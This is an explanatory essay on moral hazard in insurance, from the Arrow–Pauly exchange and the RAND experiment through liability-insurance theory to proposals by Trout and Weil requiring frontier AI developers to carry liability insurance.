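# Moral hazard in insurance: Arrow, Pauly and proposals to make AI developers carry liability insurance

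## What Arrow and Pauly said about insurance and behaviour

Moral hazard occurs when people change their behaviour in ways that raise expected losses because insurance covers part of those losses. A shopkeeper with fire insurance may put off repairing the wiring, which economists call ex ante moral hazard because it comes before the loss. A patient whose insurer pays every bill may see the doctor more often, which they call ex post moral hazard because it comes after the loss.

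Insurers used the phrase "moral hazard" long before economists did. To fire and life companies in the nineteenth century, it meant bad character and temptation, and their manuals told agents to turn away a suspicious applicant whatever premium he offered. Kenneth Arrow (1963) brought the idea into modern economics in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, and Mark Pauly (1968) answered him in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*. People still use the terms of that exchange when they argue about compulsory insurance, most recently over whether AI developers should have to carry liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to others for harm it caused. Opponents object that an insured developer would take less care.

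### Why people insure at all

Arrow's case for insurance begins with risk aversion, the preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average. Most people are risk-averse because an extra thousand dollars matters less to them the richer they are. Take an invented household that owns $100,000 and runs a one-in-ten chance each year of a fire that would destroy $64,000 of it. The expected loss is $6,400. Suppose the household's satisfaction, or utility, is the square root of its wealth in thousands: 10 if there is no fire, 6 if there is. Its expected utility is then

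0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6,

which is the utility of holding $92,160 for certain. The household would therefore pay up to $7,840 to be rid of the risk. An insurer that charges the actuarially fair premium, meaning a premium equal to the expected payout, asks for only $6,400.

The insurer can afford this because it pools risks. If it covers 10,000 such households, and one fire does not make another more likely, it should expect about 1,000 fires a year, give or take 30. Its cost per policy will usually fall within $200 of $6,400. Pooling removes most of the risk without transferring it to anyone else.

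Real premiums exceed the fair level because they also cover the cost of selling policies and processing claims. Arrow reported that in 1958 expenses took 51.6 per cent of the premiums on individual health policies but only 9.5 per cent on group policies. The invented household would accept a premium of about $7,070, based on the group ratio, but refuse one of about $13,200, based on the individual ratio. Arrow thought the gap was a strong argument for widespread plans, including compulsory ones.

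At the time, insurance covered between a fifth and a quarter of American medical spending. Arrow called the welfare case for insurance of all sorts "overwhelming" and concluded that government should provide it wherever the market did not.

### Arrow on the limits of insurance

Arrow then listed some practical limits, starting with moral hazard. He wrote that the insured event should ideally be outside the individual's control, but that in real life it never completely is. The owner of a house or business may have little control over whether it burns, but carelessness somewhat affects the probability, and arson is the extreme case. In medicine, the bill depends not only on the illness but also on which doctor the patient picks and how willing the patient is to use medical services. Arrow noted the common observation that widespread medical insurance raises the demand for care.

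Arrow described two checks on moral hazard. One was coinsurance, in which the policyholder pays a fixed share of each loss. Insurers had already written it into many policies for large medical bills. The other was the physician, who acts as a controlling agent for the insurer by certifying that a treatment is necessary. Arrow considered this "a far from perfect check", because nobody controls the physicians, who may find it convenient, or pleasing to their patients, to prescribe more expensive drugs or private nurses. Other people can see what happens in surgery and during hospital stays, and he suggested that this might be why insurance for them had spread further than insurance for general practice.

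The underlying problem in these examples is that the insurer often cannot tell, after a loss, whether the policyholder could have avoided it. The insurer therefore cannot write a policy that pays only for unavoidable losses, and policyholders have less incentive to avoid losses. Arrow returned to this problem half a century later, in a commentary on the lecture that became Amy Finkelstein's *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance* (2014). He said that the owner of a car with a smashed windscreen has little to decide, because the windscreen has to be replaced, whereas an illness involves many decisions, some medically important and some only about comfort, that the insurer cannot easily observe.

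In 1963 Arrow did not believe that any of this changed the case for much wider insurance.

### Pauly's reply

Pauly thought that it did. In his comment, he starts with an ordinary demand curve, which gives the amount of care a person would buy at each price, and considers what happens when insurance covers all costs. In a made-up example, a patient has an even chance of falling ill this year. If she does, a first visit to the doctor is worth $100 to her, a second $80, a third $60, a fourth $40 and a fifth $20. Each visit costs $50 to provide.

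Without insurance, the patient stops after three visits, because a fourth is worth less to her than its price. With full insurance, she pays nothing per visit and goes five times. The last two visits together cost $100 but are worth $60 to her, so every illness now wastes $40.

The insurer has to base the premium on the five visits she will make if she is insured and falls ill. At even odds of illness, the fair premium is $125, compared with $75 if she made only three. Without insurance, she gets $240 worth of care for $150 when she is ill, an average gain of $45 a year. With insurance, she gets $300 worth of care when she is ill, or $150 a year on average, and pays $125 every year, so her average gain is $25. Insurance therefore leaves her $20 a year worse off on average but removes the risk of a $150 bill. If removing that risk is worth less than $20 a year to her, she is better off without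 the policy, even though she is risk-averse.

She can't solve the problem by choosing to use less care, either. In a pool of a thousand policyholders, her two extra visits add only ten cents to each premium and give her care worth $60 to her. Everyone else has the same incentive, so everyone goes five times and the premium rises by $50. Pauly identified this as a prisoners' dilemma: each person does best by taking more, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back.

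The damage depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Insuring a patient who would have the same operation at any price wastes nothing, and Arrow's argument holds in full for that operation. Where demand is responsive, the waste can exceed the value of the protection. Pauly concluded that some uncertain medical expenses "will not and should not be insured" (quoted in *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, a retrospective from PennLDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute). This undercuts Arrow's inference that government should step in where a market is missing, since the market may be missing because people who understood the premium would not want the policy. But moral hazard does not necessarily defeat the case for public provision, as Grubel (1971) argued against Pauly in *Risk, Uncertainty and Moral Hazard*.

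### Was it immoral?

The insurance textbooks that Pauly cited defined moral hazard as a policyholder's failure to live up to accepted moral standards. Pauly disagreed, writing that seeking more care when insured was a result "not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". People buy more of most things when the price falls, and the invented patient did so without deceiving anyone.

Arrow's rejoinder appeared directly after Pauly's comment in the same journal. Arrow conceded that Pauly had convincingly shown that complete insurance is no longer optimal when the method of insurance influences demand. But he rejected the idea that an act is beyond reproach because it is rational, citing Judas Iscariot as someone who had made a profitable transaction. In Arrow's view, a successful economy needs enough trust between principals (those who rely on others to act for them) and agents (those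 who act for them) that agents will not cheat even when they would gain from it. In their history *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Grignon, Hurley and colleagues identify three controls in the rejoinder: rationing by the insurer, doctors' professional ethics, and patients' willingness to follow commonly accepted norms.

Pauly later answered that economists have no theory to predict how trust and norms change, and should work with prices and incomes, which they can analyse. That is a fair complaint about method, but Arrow's point still stands, because the prisoners' dilemma wastes money only where nothing restrains people, and whether anything does varies between kinds of insurance. Grignon and colleagues trace the disagreement to how the two men saw medicine. Arrow thought the doctor makes most of the decisions and is therefore the person to control, while Pauly saw the patient as a consumer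 facing a price.

### What the RAND experiment found

How much patients respond to price is hard to measure from ordinary data, because people who expect to be ill buy more insurance. In 1974 the US government therefore began the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. Manning, Newhouse and colleagues (1987) report its results for about 5,800 people in six places, from Seattle to rural South Carolina, in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*. The researchers randomly assigned families to plans that left them paying nothing, 25, 50 or 95 per cent of their medical bills for three or five years. The plans capped each family's annual payments at 5, 10 or 15 per cent of its income, or at $1,000 if that was less. Each family also received a lump sum so that it would not lose money by taking part.

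| Share of the bill the patient paid | People using any care in a year | Average yearly spending (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | $777 |
| 25% | 79% | $630 |
| 50% | 74% | $583 |
| 95% | 68% | $534 |

Spending on the 95 per cent plan was 31 per cent below spending on the free plan. (Finkelstein, describing the same comparison, puts the gap at almost two-fifths.) Most of the difference came from people who never went to the doctor. Manning and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about −0.2, meaning a 10 per cent rise in the price patients pay cuts their use of care by about 2 per cent. The sick responded to price as much as the healthy did.

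Oregon provided a second randomised study in 2008, when it held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for the poor. Finkelstein reports that coverage raised medical spending by about 25 per cent. Both studies show that ex post moral hazard in health insurance is real, though at the RAND elasticity it is much milder than for the invented patient.

It is harder to say whether the extra care was wasted. The RAND researchers could rule out any clinically significant benefit from the additional services for the average participant. But poor adults with high blood pressure benefited enough to imply a fall of about 10 per cent a year in their mortality. Grignon and colleagues review further work on the same data, which found that patients who faced a higher price cut back on effective treatments as well as ineffective ones. This casts some doubt on Pauly's method, which measures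 the value of care by what a patient will pay for it.

### Nyman's objection

The economist John Nyman criticised the method on different grounds in the late 1990s. Suppose a woman with $50,000 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of an illness that costs $300,000 to treat. She can't pay for the treatment herself, but she can get it if she buys insurance at a fair premium of $3,000. An economist who takes uninsured demand as the benchmark has to count the whole $300,000 as excess spending. Nyman's reply is that she bought the policy precisely to move income from the years when she is well to the year when she is ill, and to spend it on getting better.

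Nyman's argument suggests asking what the patient would buy if the insurer paid her the same money in cash on diagnosis, to spend as she liked. Any care she would still buy is worth its cost to her, and only the rest is a loss. She would very likely still buy the $300,000 treatment. The fourth and fifth visits in the earlier example would be a loss, since a patient who had the cash but faced a price of $50 a visit would still stop at about three.

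Defenders of the standard view accept Nyman's logic but dispute the size of the effect. According to Grignon and colleagues, Manning and a co-author used the RAND data and attributed most of the extra spending to price alone. Nyman and a co-author assumed that spending on care rises faster with income and estimated a much smaller loss. Pauly granted that the seriously ill gain from the transfer, but noted that the premium makes everyone else a little poorer. The RAND experiment cannot settle the matter because its cap on what families paid fully protected them against very large bills, so nobody in it faced the choice Nyman describes. Nyman seems right about expensive treatment for grave illness, and Pauly about routine care. Economists still typically count the extra spending as a social cost. In *Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard*, Acquatella and Marone trace the influence of this practice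 on policy to Pauly's comment.

### Care before the loss

Pauly's model covers only ex post moral hazard. It takes the illness as given and includes no precautions, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that insurance makes people careless, which is about ex ante moral hazard. Grignon and colleagues write that Arrow and Pauly both dealt only with the ex post kind. That is true of their analyses of medical care, but Arrow's remark about carelessness and fire is plainly about the ex ante kind.

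Others worked out the theory. Finkelstein credits Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, writing in 1972, with the ex ante idea in health insurance. More generally, Arnott and Stiglitz state that when insurers cannot perfectly monitor what the insured do to avoid accidents, the insured do not bear the full consequences of their actions and tend to have less incentive to avoid accidents.

There is little evidence of this effect in health insurance. For example, Finkelstein and her colleagues found no change in smoking in the first year of the Oregon study, though doctors' advice to the newly insured may have masked an effect. There is also good reason to expect little effect, because much of what people fear in an illness is pain, disability and death. Insurance can't remove those, so the insured still have strong reason to stay well. By contrast, a firm that harms strangers stands to lose mostly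 money, apart from damage to its reputation, and a liability policy can cover the financial loss in full.

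## How liability insurance changes the care a firm takes

Suppose that a firm's work could cause an accident that does $1,000 million of harm to strangers. The firm can make the accident less likely by spending money on care, such as inspections or staff training. In millions of dollars a year, let x be its spending on care, and let L = 1,000 be the harm. Suppose also that the yearly probability of an accident is

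p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x).

A firm that spends nothing on precautions runs a 10 per cent risk. The first million it spends halves that risk, and each further million reduces the risk by less than the one before.

The efficient level of care minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L. At the margin, each dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by 0.1L/(1 + x)² dollars, so more care is worthwhile as long as that reduction exceeds one dollar. The reduction equals one dollar when (1 + x)² = 100, so the efficient x is 9. The risk is then 1 per cent, the expected harm is 10 and the total cost is 19.

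Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. An uninsured firm that can afford to pay therefore also has costs of x + p(x)L. If it is risk-neutral, meaning it considers only its average costs, it will spend 9 without further prompting.

### Flat premiums and premiums that track care

Now let the firm insure, and let S be its stake, the part of the loss that it would still pay itself. If the premium is flat, so that the firm pays the same however careful it is, the firm minimises x + p(x)S. The same calculation as before gives

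x = √(0.1S) − 1,

or zero where that is negative. A policy that pays 75 per cent of every claim leaves a stake of 250, and the firm spends 4. A fifth million would reduce expected harm by 3.3 million, but the firm would keep only a quarter of that saving, about 0.8 million, so it stops.

The insurer will expect this. If it sold the policy for 7.5, the fair premium for a firm that spends 9 on care, the firm could lower its total costs from 19 to 16.5 by cutting care to 4. The insurer would then pay out 15 a year on average, so it has to charge 15 from the start. The firm ends up paying 24 in all, 5 more than if it had never insured. Pauly's patient has the same problem with visits to the doctor. The firm would gain if the insurer believed its promise to be careful, but an insurer that cannot check has no reason to believe it.

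A premium that depends on the firm's care solves the problem. If the insurer can observe x and charges 1,000p(x) for full cover, any care that reduces expected harm reduces the premium by the same amount. The firm goes back to spending 9, even though it would pay nothing after an accident.

| The firm's insurance | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 | 19 |
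| 75 per cent, flat premium | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Full, flat premium | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Full, premium tracks care | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) analyses insurers that observe how much care the insured takes separately from insurers that do not. Arnott and Stiglitz note that competitive markets typically offer incomplete cover when insurers do not observe care. Incomplete cover gives a firm a reason to take care because the firm bears part of any loss. A law that compels firms to buy full cover removes that reason.

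### Firms that cannot pay

The main argument for making insurance compulsory concerns firms that could not pay for the harm they might cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Suppose the firm in the example has only 250 in assets and pays for care and premiums out of revenue, so that the 250 stays intact. Without insurance, the most it can lose is 250, the same as under the 75 per cent policy, so it again spends 4 on care. Expected harm is 20, of which the firm pays 5 and its victims bear 15.

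The firm won't insure voluntarily. Without insurance, it expects to pay 9 a year for care and liability combined. With full cover, it would pay at least 19, because the premium would also cover losses that now fall on the victims. Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that no risk-neutral firm will buy cover if its assets are worth less than the harm it could cause, and that risk-averse firms won't either if their assets are low enough.

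Shavell also proved that when the law requires full cover, firms take the efficient amount of care if insurers observe it and none if they don't. In the example, compulsory insurance raises care from 4 to 9 if insurers observe it and lowers it from 4 to 0 if they don't. Shavell illustrates this with an electricity company that has a net worth of $200 million and must carry a $1 billion policy for a nuclear plant. The company might skip extra safety inspections or better worker training if neither would affect its premium. Without insurance, it would have some reason to take care because an accident could cost it its $200 million.

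The firm's spending on care falls to zero only if the cover is full. Suppose the law requires only 750 of cover, at a flat premium, and the firm must pay the rest of any claim. The firm could still lose its whole 250, so it spends 4 on care, as before. Victims now receive everything they are owed.

Compulsory cover can make a firm more careful even if the insurer observes care imperfectly. Suppose the premium for full cover reflects only a fraction k of each change in expected harm. The firm then chooses its care as if it stood to lose 1,000k. At k = 0.25 it spends 4, the same as without insurance, and at any higher k it spends more. For a firm with assets of 100, the break-even k is 0.1. The smaller a firm's assets are relative to the harm it could do, the less its insurer needs to know about its care for compulsory cover to improve on no insurance.

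Compulsory cover also affects the activity level, or how much of the risky work firms do. The uninsured firm with 250 in assets pays 9 for an activity that costs society 24, so it will carry on even if the activity earns only 15. With a fair premium, the firm pays for all of the expected harm, whether or not the insurer can observe care. But with full cover at a flat premium, the firm takes no care and pays 100, so it would abandon an activity worth 50 even though the activity would be well worth doing carefully.

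The care a firm takes also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less than due care, which here costs 9. For a firm with assets of 250, spending 9 and escaping liability has the same total cost as spending 4 and risking the 250. Any uninsured firm with more than 250 will therefore take full care, whereas under strict liability it would need assets of 1,000 to do so. For this reason, Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence.

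### When the money comes out of the firm's assets

The assumption about revenue matters because a firm that pays for care out of its assets leaves less for its victims to claim. The victims therefore bear part of the cost of care, which makes it cheaper for the firm. In theory, this effect, which T. R. Beard examined in 1990, can lead a firm with few assets to take too much care. In the example, it would raise the spending of the firm with 250 only from 4 to 4.01. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely.

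Paying a premium out of its assets reduces a firm's care, because the firm then has less left to lose. With 750 of cover at a flat premium, care in the example would fall from 4 to about 3.8.

In an example of Shavell's, this small effect makes a minimum asset requirement better than an insurance requirement. Half the people who might carry on an activity have assets of 50 and half have 20. An accident would cause harm of 100, and each person can reduce its probability from 15 to 10 per cent by spending 2.49. Doing so lowers expected liability by 2.5 for people with assets of 50, so they take care, but by only 1 for people with 20, who don't. If the law admits only people with assets of 50, everyone who takes part is careful. An insurance requirement high enough to drive out the poorer half would force the richer half to insure as well. After paying premiums, they would have less than 46.34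 at stake, so they would stop taking care because it would save them less than 2.32, which is below its cost of 2.49.

Shavell shows that when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement. Requiring insurance makes poorer firms more careful, and it lets a firm operate if it can afford a premium of 10, even if it could never show assets of 1,000. When insurers cannot observe care, either requirement may be better.

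### Why strangers are worse placed than customers

The formula also shows why moral hazard is usually worse when the victim is a third party. S includes any loss the firm would suffer from an accident beyond the insured claim. If the accident would also cost the firm 90 in lost business, then under full cover at a flat premium it would spend 2 on care instead of nothing. People with health insurance have a stake of this kind because they still suffer the pain and disability, but a firm that harms only strangers may have almost none.

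Customers who know a product is dangerous can refuse to pay as much for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer. Shavell concludes that insurance and asset requirements tend to be undesirable where a firm's victims are its own customers, and that his case for them applies to harm to others. Strangers to the firm can't influence its safety through the price they pay, and they have no say in its insurance policy. The insurer and the firm can agree on a coverage limit well below the possible harm and leave the victims to bear the rest.

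In *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, Parsons describes four hazards that liability insurers face. One is the policyholder's carelessness, and he links the other three to claimants, the law and underwriting. He argues that these three add uncertainty that is generally absent when people insure their own losses.

### Compulsory car insurance

The best-known evidence that compulsory liability insurance leads to more deaths comes from American roads. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made car insurance compulsory. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per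 cent.

Drivers who choose to insure may differ from those who don't, so Cohen and Dehejia studied changes in the number of insured drivers caused by compulsory insurance laws. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increased traffic deaths by about 2 per cent. Parra and Winter (2023) observe in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that car policies cannot specify how much attention a driver pays to the road. Newly insured drivers were therefore in much the same position as the firm with a flat premium.

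The direct effect of the laws on deaths is much less clear. The estimate was slightly negative in one specification and slightly positive in another, and neither was statistically significant. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal, which offset some of the harm. That may be right, but the 2 per cent figure is in effect the change in deaths after the laws divided by the change in uninsured driving, so uncertainty about the change in deaths makes the figure uncertain too.

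Two other results also suggest that drivers take less care when they are less exposed to liability. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that state no-fault laws, which limit the right to sue other drivers, raised deaths by about 6 per cent. *On the road again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, finds higher death rates where the law required more cover. Careless drivers also risk their own lives, which gives them a reason to take care even when insured. A firm whose accidents hurt only other people lacks that reason, so insurance might reduce its care more.

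### Oil and gas producers in Texas

Texas provides evidence for the opposite effect. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to post a bond, under which a private company guarantees, for a premium, that the producer will meet its environmental obligations. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used state records to measure the law's effects. The rule applied to each firm when it first renewed its annual licence after March 2002. Because the state regulator had assigned the renewal months, firms could not choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare firms that already had a bond with those not yet required to have one.

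Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent went out of business in the year the rule took effect, compared with 16.5 per cent the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7 per cent. The smaller firms that remained cut production by about 5 per cent when their bonds began, and most of the lost output moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

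Environmental results also improved. Before the rule, small firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.09 unplugged wells for each lease they had operated; afterwards they abandoned about 0.03. The total fell from about 16 such wells a month to 3. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, reports a clear drop in water-protection violations among small drillers and no meaningful change among large ones. The judgment-proof model predicts this pattern, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they did.

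Some of the improvement came from the worst firms leaving, which changed who drilled and how much, but not how careful the remaining firms were. A bond is also stricter than ordinary liability insurance, because the issuer can usually make the producer repay whatever it pays out. The Texas results are therefore good evidence for making firms pay for the damage they cause, but weaker evidence about insurance policies that cover that cost for them.

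### Why the results point in opposite directions

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to reconcile such findings. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, starts with whatever distorted firms' care before they bought insurance. Insurance then adds moral hazard, but the insurer also tries to prevent losses. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

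Small producers in Texas had been able to escape their debts through bankruptcy, so the bond requirement had a lot of room to improve their behaviour. The companies that sold the bonds set premiums by each producer's finances and safety record, and an abandoned well is easy to find. Many uninsured drivers also had few assets, but they already had a strong reason to avoid a crash, and their insurers could not watch them drive. Drivers could also ignore the insurance law and keep driving, whereas a Texas producer could not renew its licence without a bond.

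## Proposals to make AI developers insure, and the moral hazard objection

Cristian Trout and Gabriel Weil have each proposed that the law require frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to carry liability insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably benefit from such a law, although other organisations funded the research. Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston. Both accept that insurance creates moral hazard but think a well-written law could overcome it.

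### Trout's argument from nuclear power

American electricity companies refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited what an accident could cost them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the system they still use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of claims. The nuclear operators together pay about the next $13 billion, through charges on every licensed reactor after an accident at any one of them. The government pays claims above that.

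*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, capped and exclusive (victims could sue only the developer), and developers would have to insure against it.

Trout's case for making AI developers insure draws partly on the judgment-proof model, but adds other reasons. The developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the dangers, a form of the winner's curse. A premium makes them pay now for a cost they would otherwise discount. Trout also expects insurers to act as private regulators. With so few past disasters to learn from, they would have to model the risks and inspect the developers. They would probably also have to pool their capital to offer enough cover, and a single pool has no rivals to copy its safety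 research or undercut its premiums. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory cover for reactors, sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. A federal regulator also oversees nuclear operators, so their safety record can't be attributed to insurers alone. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Making developers exclusively liable also gives businesses that use AI less reason to be careful with it. Trout responds that these businesses can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous.

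### Weil's case for insurers in place of auditors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, starts with an alternative to requiring insurance. Several bills would have government-licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, check developers' safety work. Developers would typically choose and pay their own auditor. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were under pressure to be lenient because issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay the resulting claims if it is too lenient.

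Supporters of the auditing model often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to certify the safety of electrical goods. Weil replies that fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894, and that it earned its authority while it answered to them. Manufacturers can safely pay for its tests today because the people a product might hurt are usually its buyers, who therefore want the tests to be rigorous. With frontier AI, much of the harm would fall on people who didn't buy it.

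Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers were solvent, but leave judgements about safety to them. Each policy would run for a year and cover everything the developer does. A big new training run, or a decision to let the public download a model, would trigger a fresh assessment. Insurers would base premiums on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely people use the model. They would charge more when they could not tell how dangerous a model was, so a developer could lower its premium by disclosing more.

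### The moral hazard objection

A developer decides how long to test a model, how well to guard it against theft and what its agents may do unsupervised. An insurance mandate would move losses from the developer to an insurer that sees little of those decisions. Nearly all the relevant experts work for the developers. Schwarcz and Wolff, drawing on cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could price the risk of an individual AI company.

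Insurers' recent record with AI supports the objection. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that neither mentioned AI nor charged for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The tasks that agents can complete are also doubling in length about every four months, so claims data go out of date before insurers can use them.

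In the earlier example, k was the fraction of each change in expected harm that shows up in the premium. Here k would be low. Insurance may still make a poor firm more careful, but a developer rich enough to pay for the harm without insurance would take less care when insured at any k below 1.

Trout replies that insurance should be compared with the incentives developers have now, which are already weak. Companies racing for market share have good reason to fix the frequent errors that annoy customers, but a precaution against a rare disaster wins them few sales. Rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. A disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company that caused it would bear only part of that damage. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Developers may also expect a rescue because, as Trout and colleagues point out, a government cannot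 credibly promise not to bail out critical sectors.

As evidence, Trout cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing the model. In one survey, 70 per cent of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. This is reasonable evidence that developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes, but it does not show how large the shortfall is.

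Even if Trout is right about the incentives, the reply shows only that insurance could help. Trout concedes that premiums might depend mainly on crude measures, such as the size of a developer's operations and the sectors that use its products, rather than on its precautions. Such premiums could still discourage developers from deploying AI too fast and too widely. The reply is therefore more convincing about the speed and scale of deployment than about how careful developers would be.

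### Which developers could pay for the harm

How much judgment-proofness matters depends on how much harm an accident does. Trout used $20 billion as a test because it is about the most liability cover that one company can buy. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay a claim of that size themselves.

The start-ups looked much weaker in mid-2025. Mistral had revenue of about $30 million a year and Anthropic about $2 billion. OpenAI took in $3.7 billion in 2024 but lost an estimated $5 billion. Trout thought a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt many of the start-ups, though OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money if their investors stayed calm. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so the strongest start-ups can probably pay more now, though a fast-growing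 company can still have little cash to spare.

A large enough harm would bankrupt any developer and its insurers. Weil notes that Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. American property and liability insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023.

Compulsory insurance can therefore solve the judgment-proof problem only for harms too large for the developer to pay for but small enough for insurers to cover. That range is wide for a small start-up but empty for Alphabet, which can pay more than any insurer would. Trout concluded, with some surprise, that judgment-proofness was not the industry's main problem, contrary to the 2024 paper. Weil still relies on the judgment-proof problem, arguing that the largest possible harms greatly exceed what AI companies' assets would sell for. They do, but insurers could not pay for most of those harms either. For the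 richest developers, the case for a mandate has to rest on the race, overconfidence and the prospect of rescue.

### Two ways to write a mandate

Trout compares a mandate that would achieve little with one that might work.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
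| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Barred |
| Captive insurers | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely supply | Several competing insurers | Too little, unless government steps in |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete for a new market. Trout expects them to keep premiums low to win customers and collect data, and to wait for claims before working out the risk. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes. A small developer that bought such a policy would be in nearly the same position as the firm with full cover at a flat premium, though its customers would still give it some reason to be careful.

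The largest developers would use a captive insurer, an insurance company they own. A captive creates little moral hazard because the loss stays within the group. But it also gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer, so the law would change almost nothing for the companies that matter most.

The deep mandate would create little moral hazard for the worst accidents. If a developer were rich enough to pay for all the harm from a $50 billion accident, a $2 billion policy would reduce its own stake to $48 billion, and by the earlier formula its spending on care would fall by about 2 per cent. A start-up with $5 billion would still stand to lose all of it. Moral hazard would be a greater problem for accidents that cost $2 billion or less, because the policy could cover the whole loss. According to Trout, Weil would prefer the insurance to start paying only after the developer's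 own assets have run out, which would remove this problem.

The policy limit also restricts the good the mandate could do. Because the mandate barely changes what developers stand to lose in a large catastrophe, any extra care has to come from the premium and the insurer's inspections and conditions.

The main practical difficulty is the supply of cover. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which would be a fair price only if the developer caused a $2 billion loss about once a decade. Most of that premium would probably be a charge for uncertainty.

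If no insurer sold the cover, the mandate would halt frontier AI development, which Trout calls a "pyrrhic victory". Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a jointly owned mutual insurer, and threaten them with a more expensive alternative if they did not. The alternative is a joint underwriting association, a pool through which the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover.

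Either body would probably have a monopoly. Trout welcomes this, because a monopolist keeps the benefit of any research that reduces claims. Weil expects competition to make premiums accurate, since an insurer that charges too little loses money. Competition works well when claims arrive soon after the premium. But an insurer could undercharge for years and look successful if it covers a disaster that may not happen for decades, so Trout's position seems stronger for catastrophes.

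### Losses too large to insure

Tail risks, which are very unlikely losses too large for private insurers to pay, make the insurer judgment-proof as well as the developer. Suppose a developer runs a yearly risk of one in 10,000 of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. An insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay only $200,000 a year for that risk, a thousandth as much, so it has almost no reason to charge for the risk or to press the developer to reduce it. Raising the limit would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay.

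Weil concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in tail risks than a paid auditor does. The proposal would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. It would also keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

Weil also suggests shared residual liability, under which every frontier developer would owe part of the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused. This arrangement, which resembles the second layer of Price-Anderson, would make more money available to pay claims and give each developer a reason to care how its rivals behave. If the others paid only after the responsible company went bankrupt, sharing the cost would not weaken that company's own incentive to take care.

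Weil's remaining answer is to make developers pay punitive damages for near misses. Suppose a careless practice each year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which nobody could pay for, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that shows how close the disaster was. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year. If courts awarded an extra $10 billion after each small accident, the developer's expected payment would also be $100 million a year, and a rich developer could afford the award. The developer would have to pay the award itself, because a flat-premium policy that covered it would weaken the incentive again.

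Courts would find these sums hard to calculate. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that some catastrophes may happen without smaller accidents beforehand as a warning. Trout proposes that the government insure the extreme risks and charge each developer a fee based on the danger it poses. This assumes the government can assess a risk that insurers cannot.

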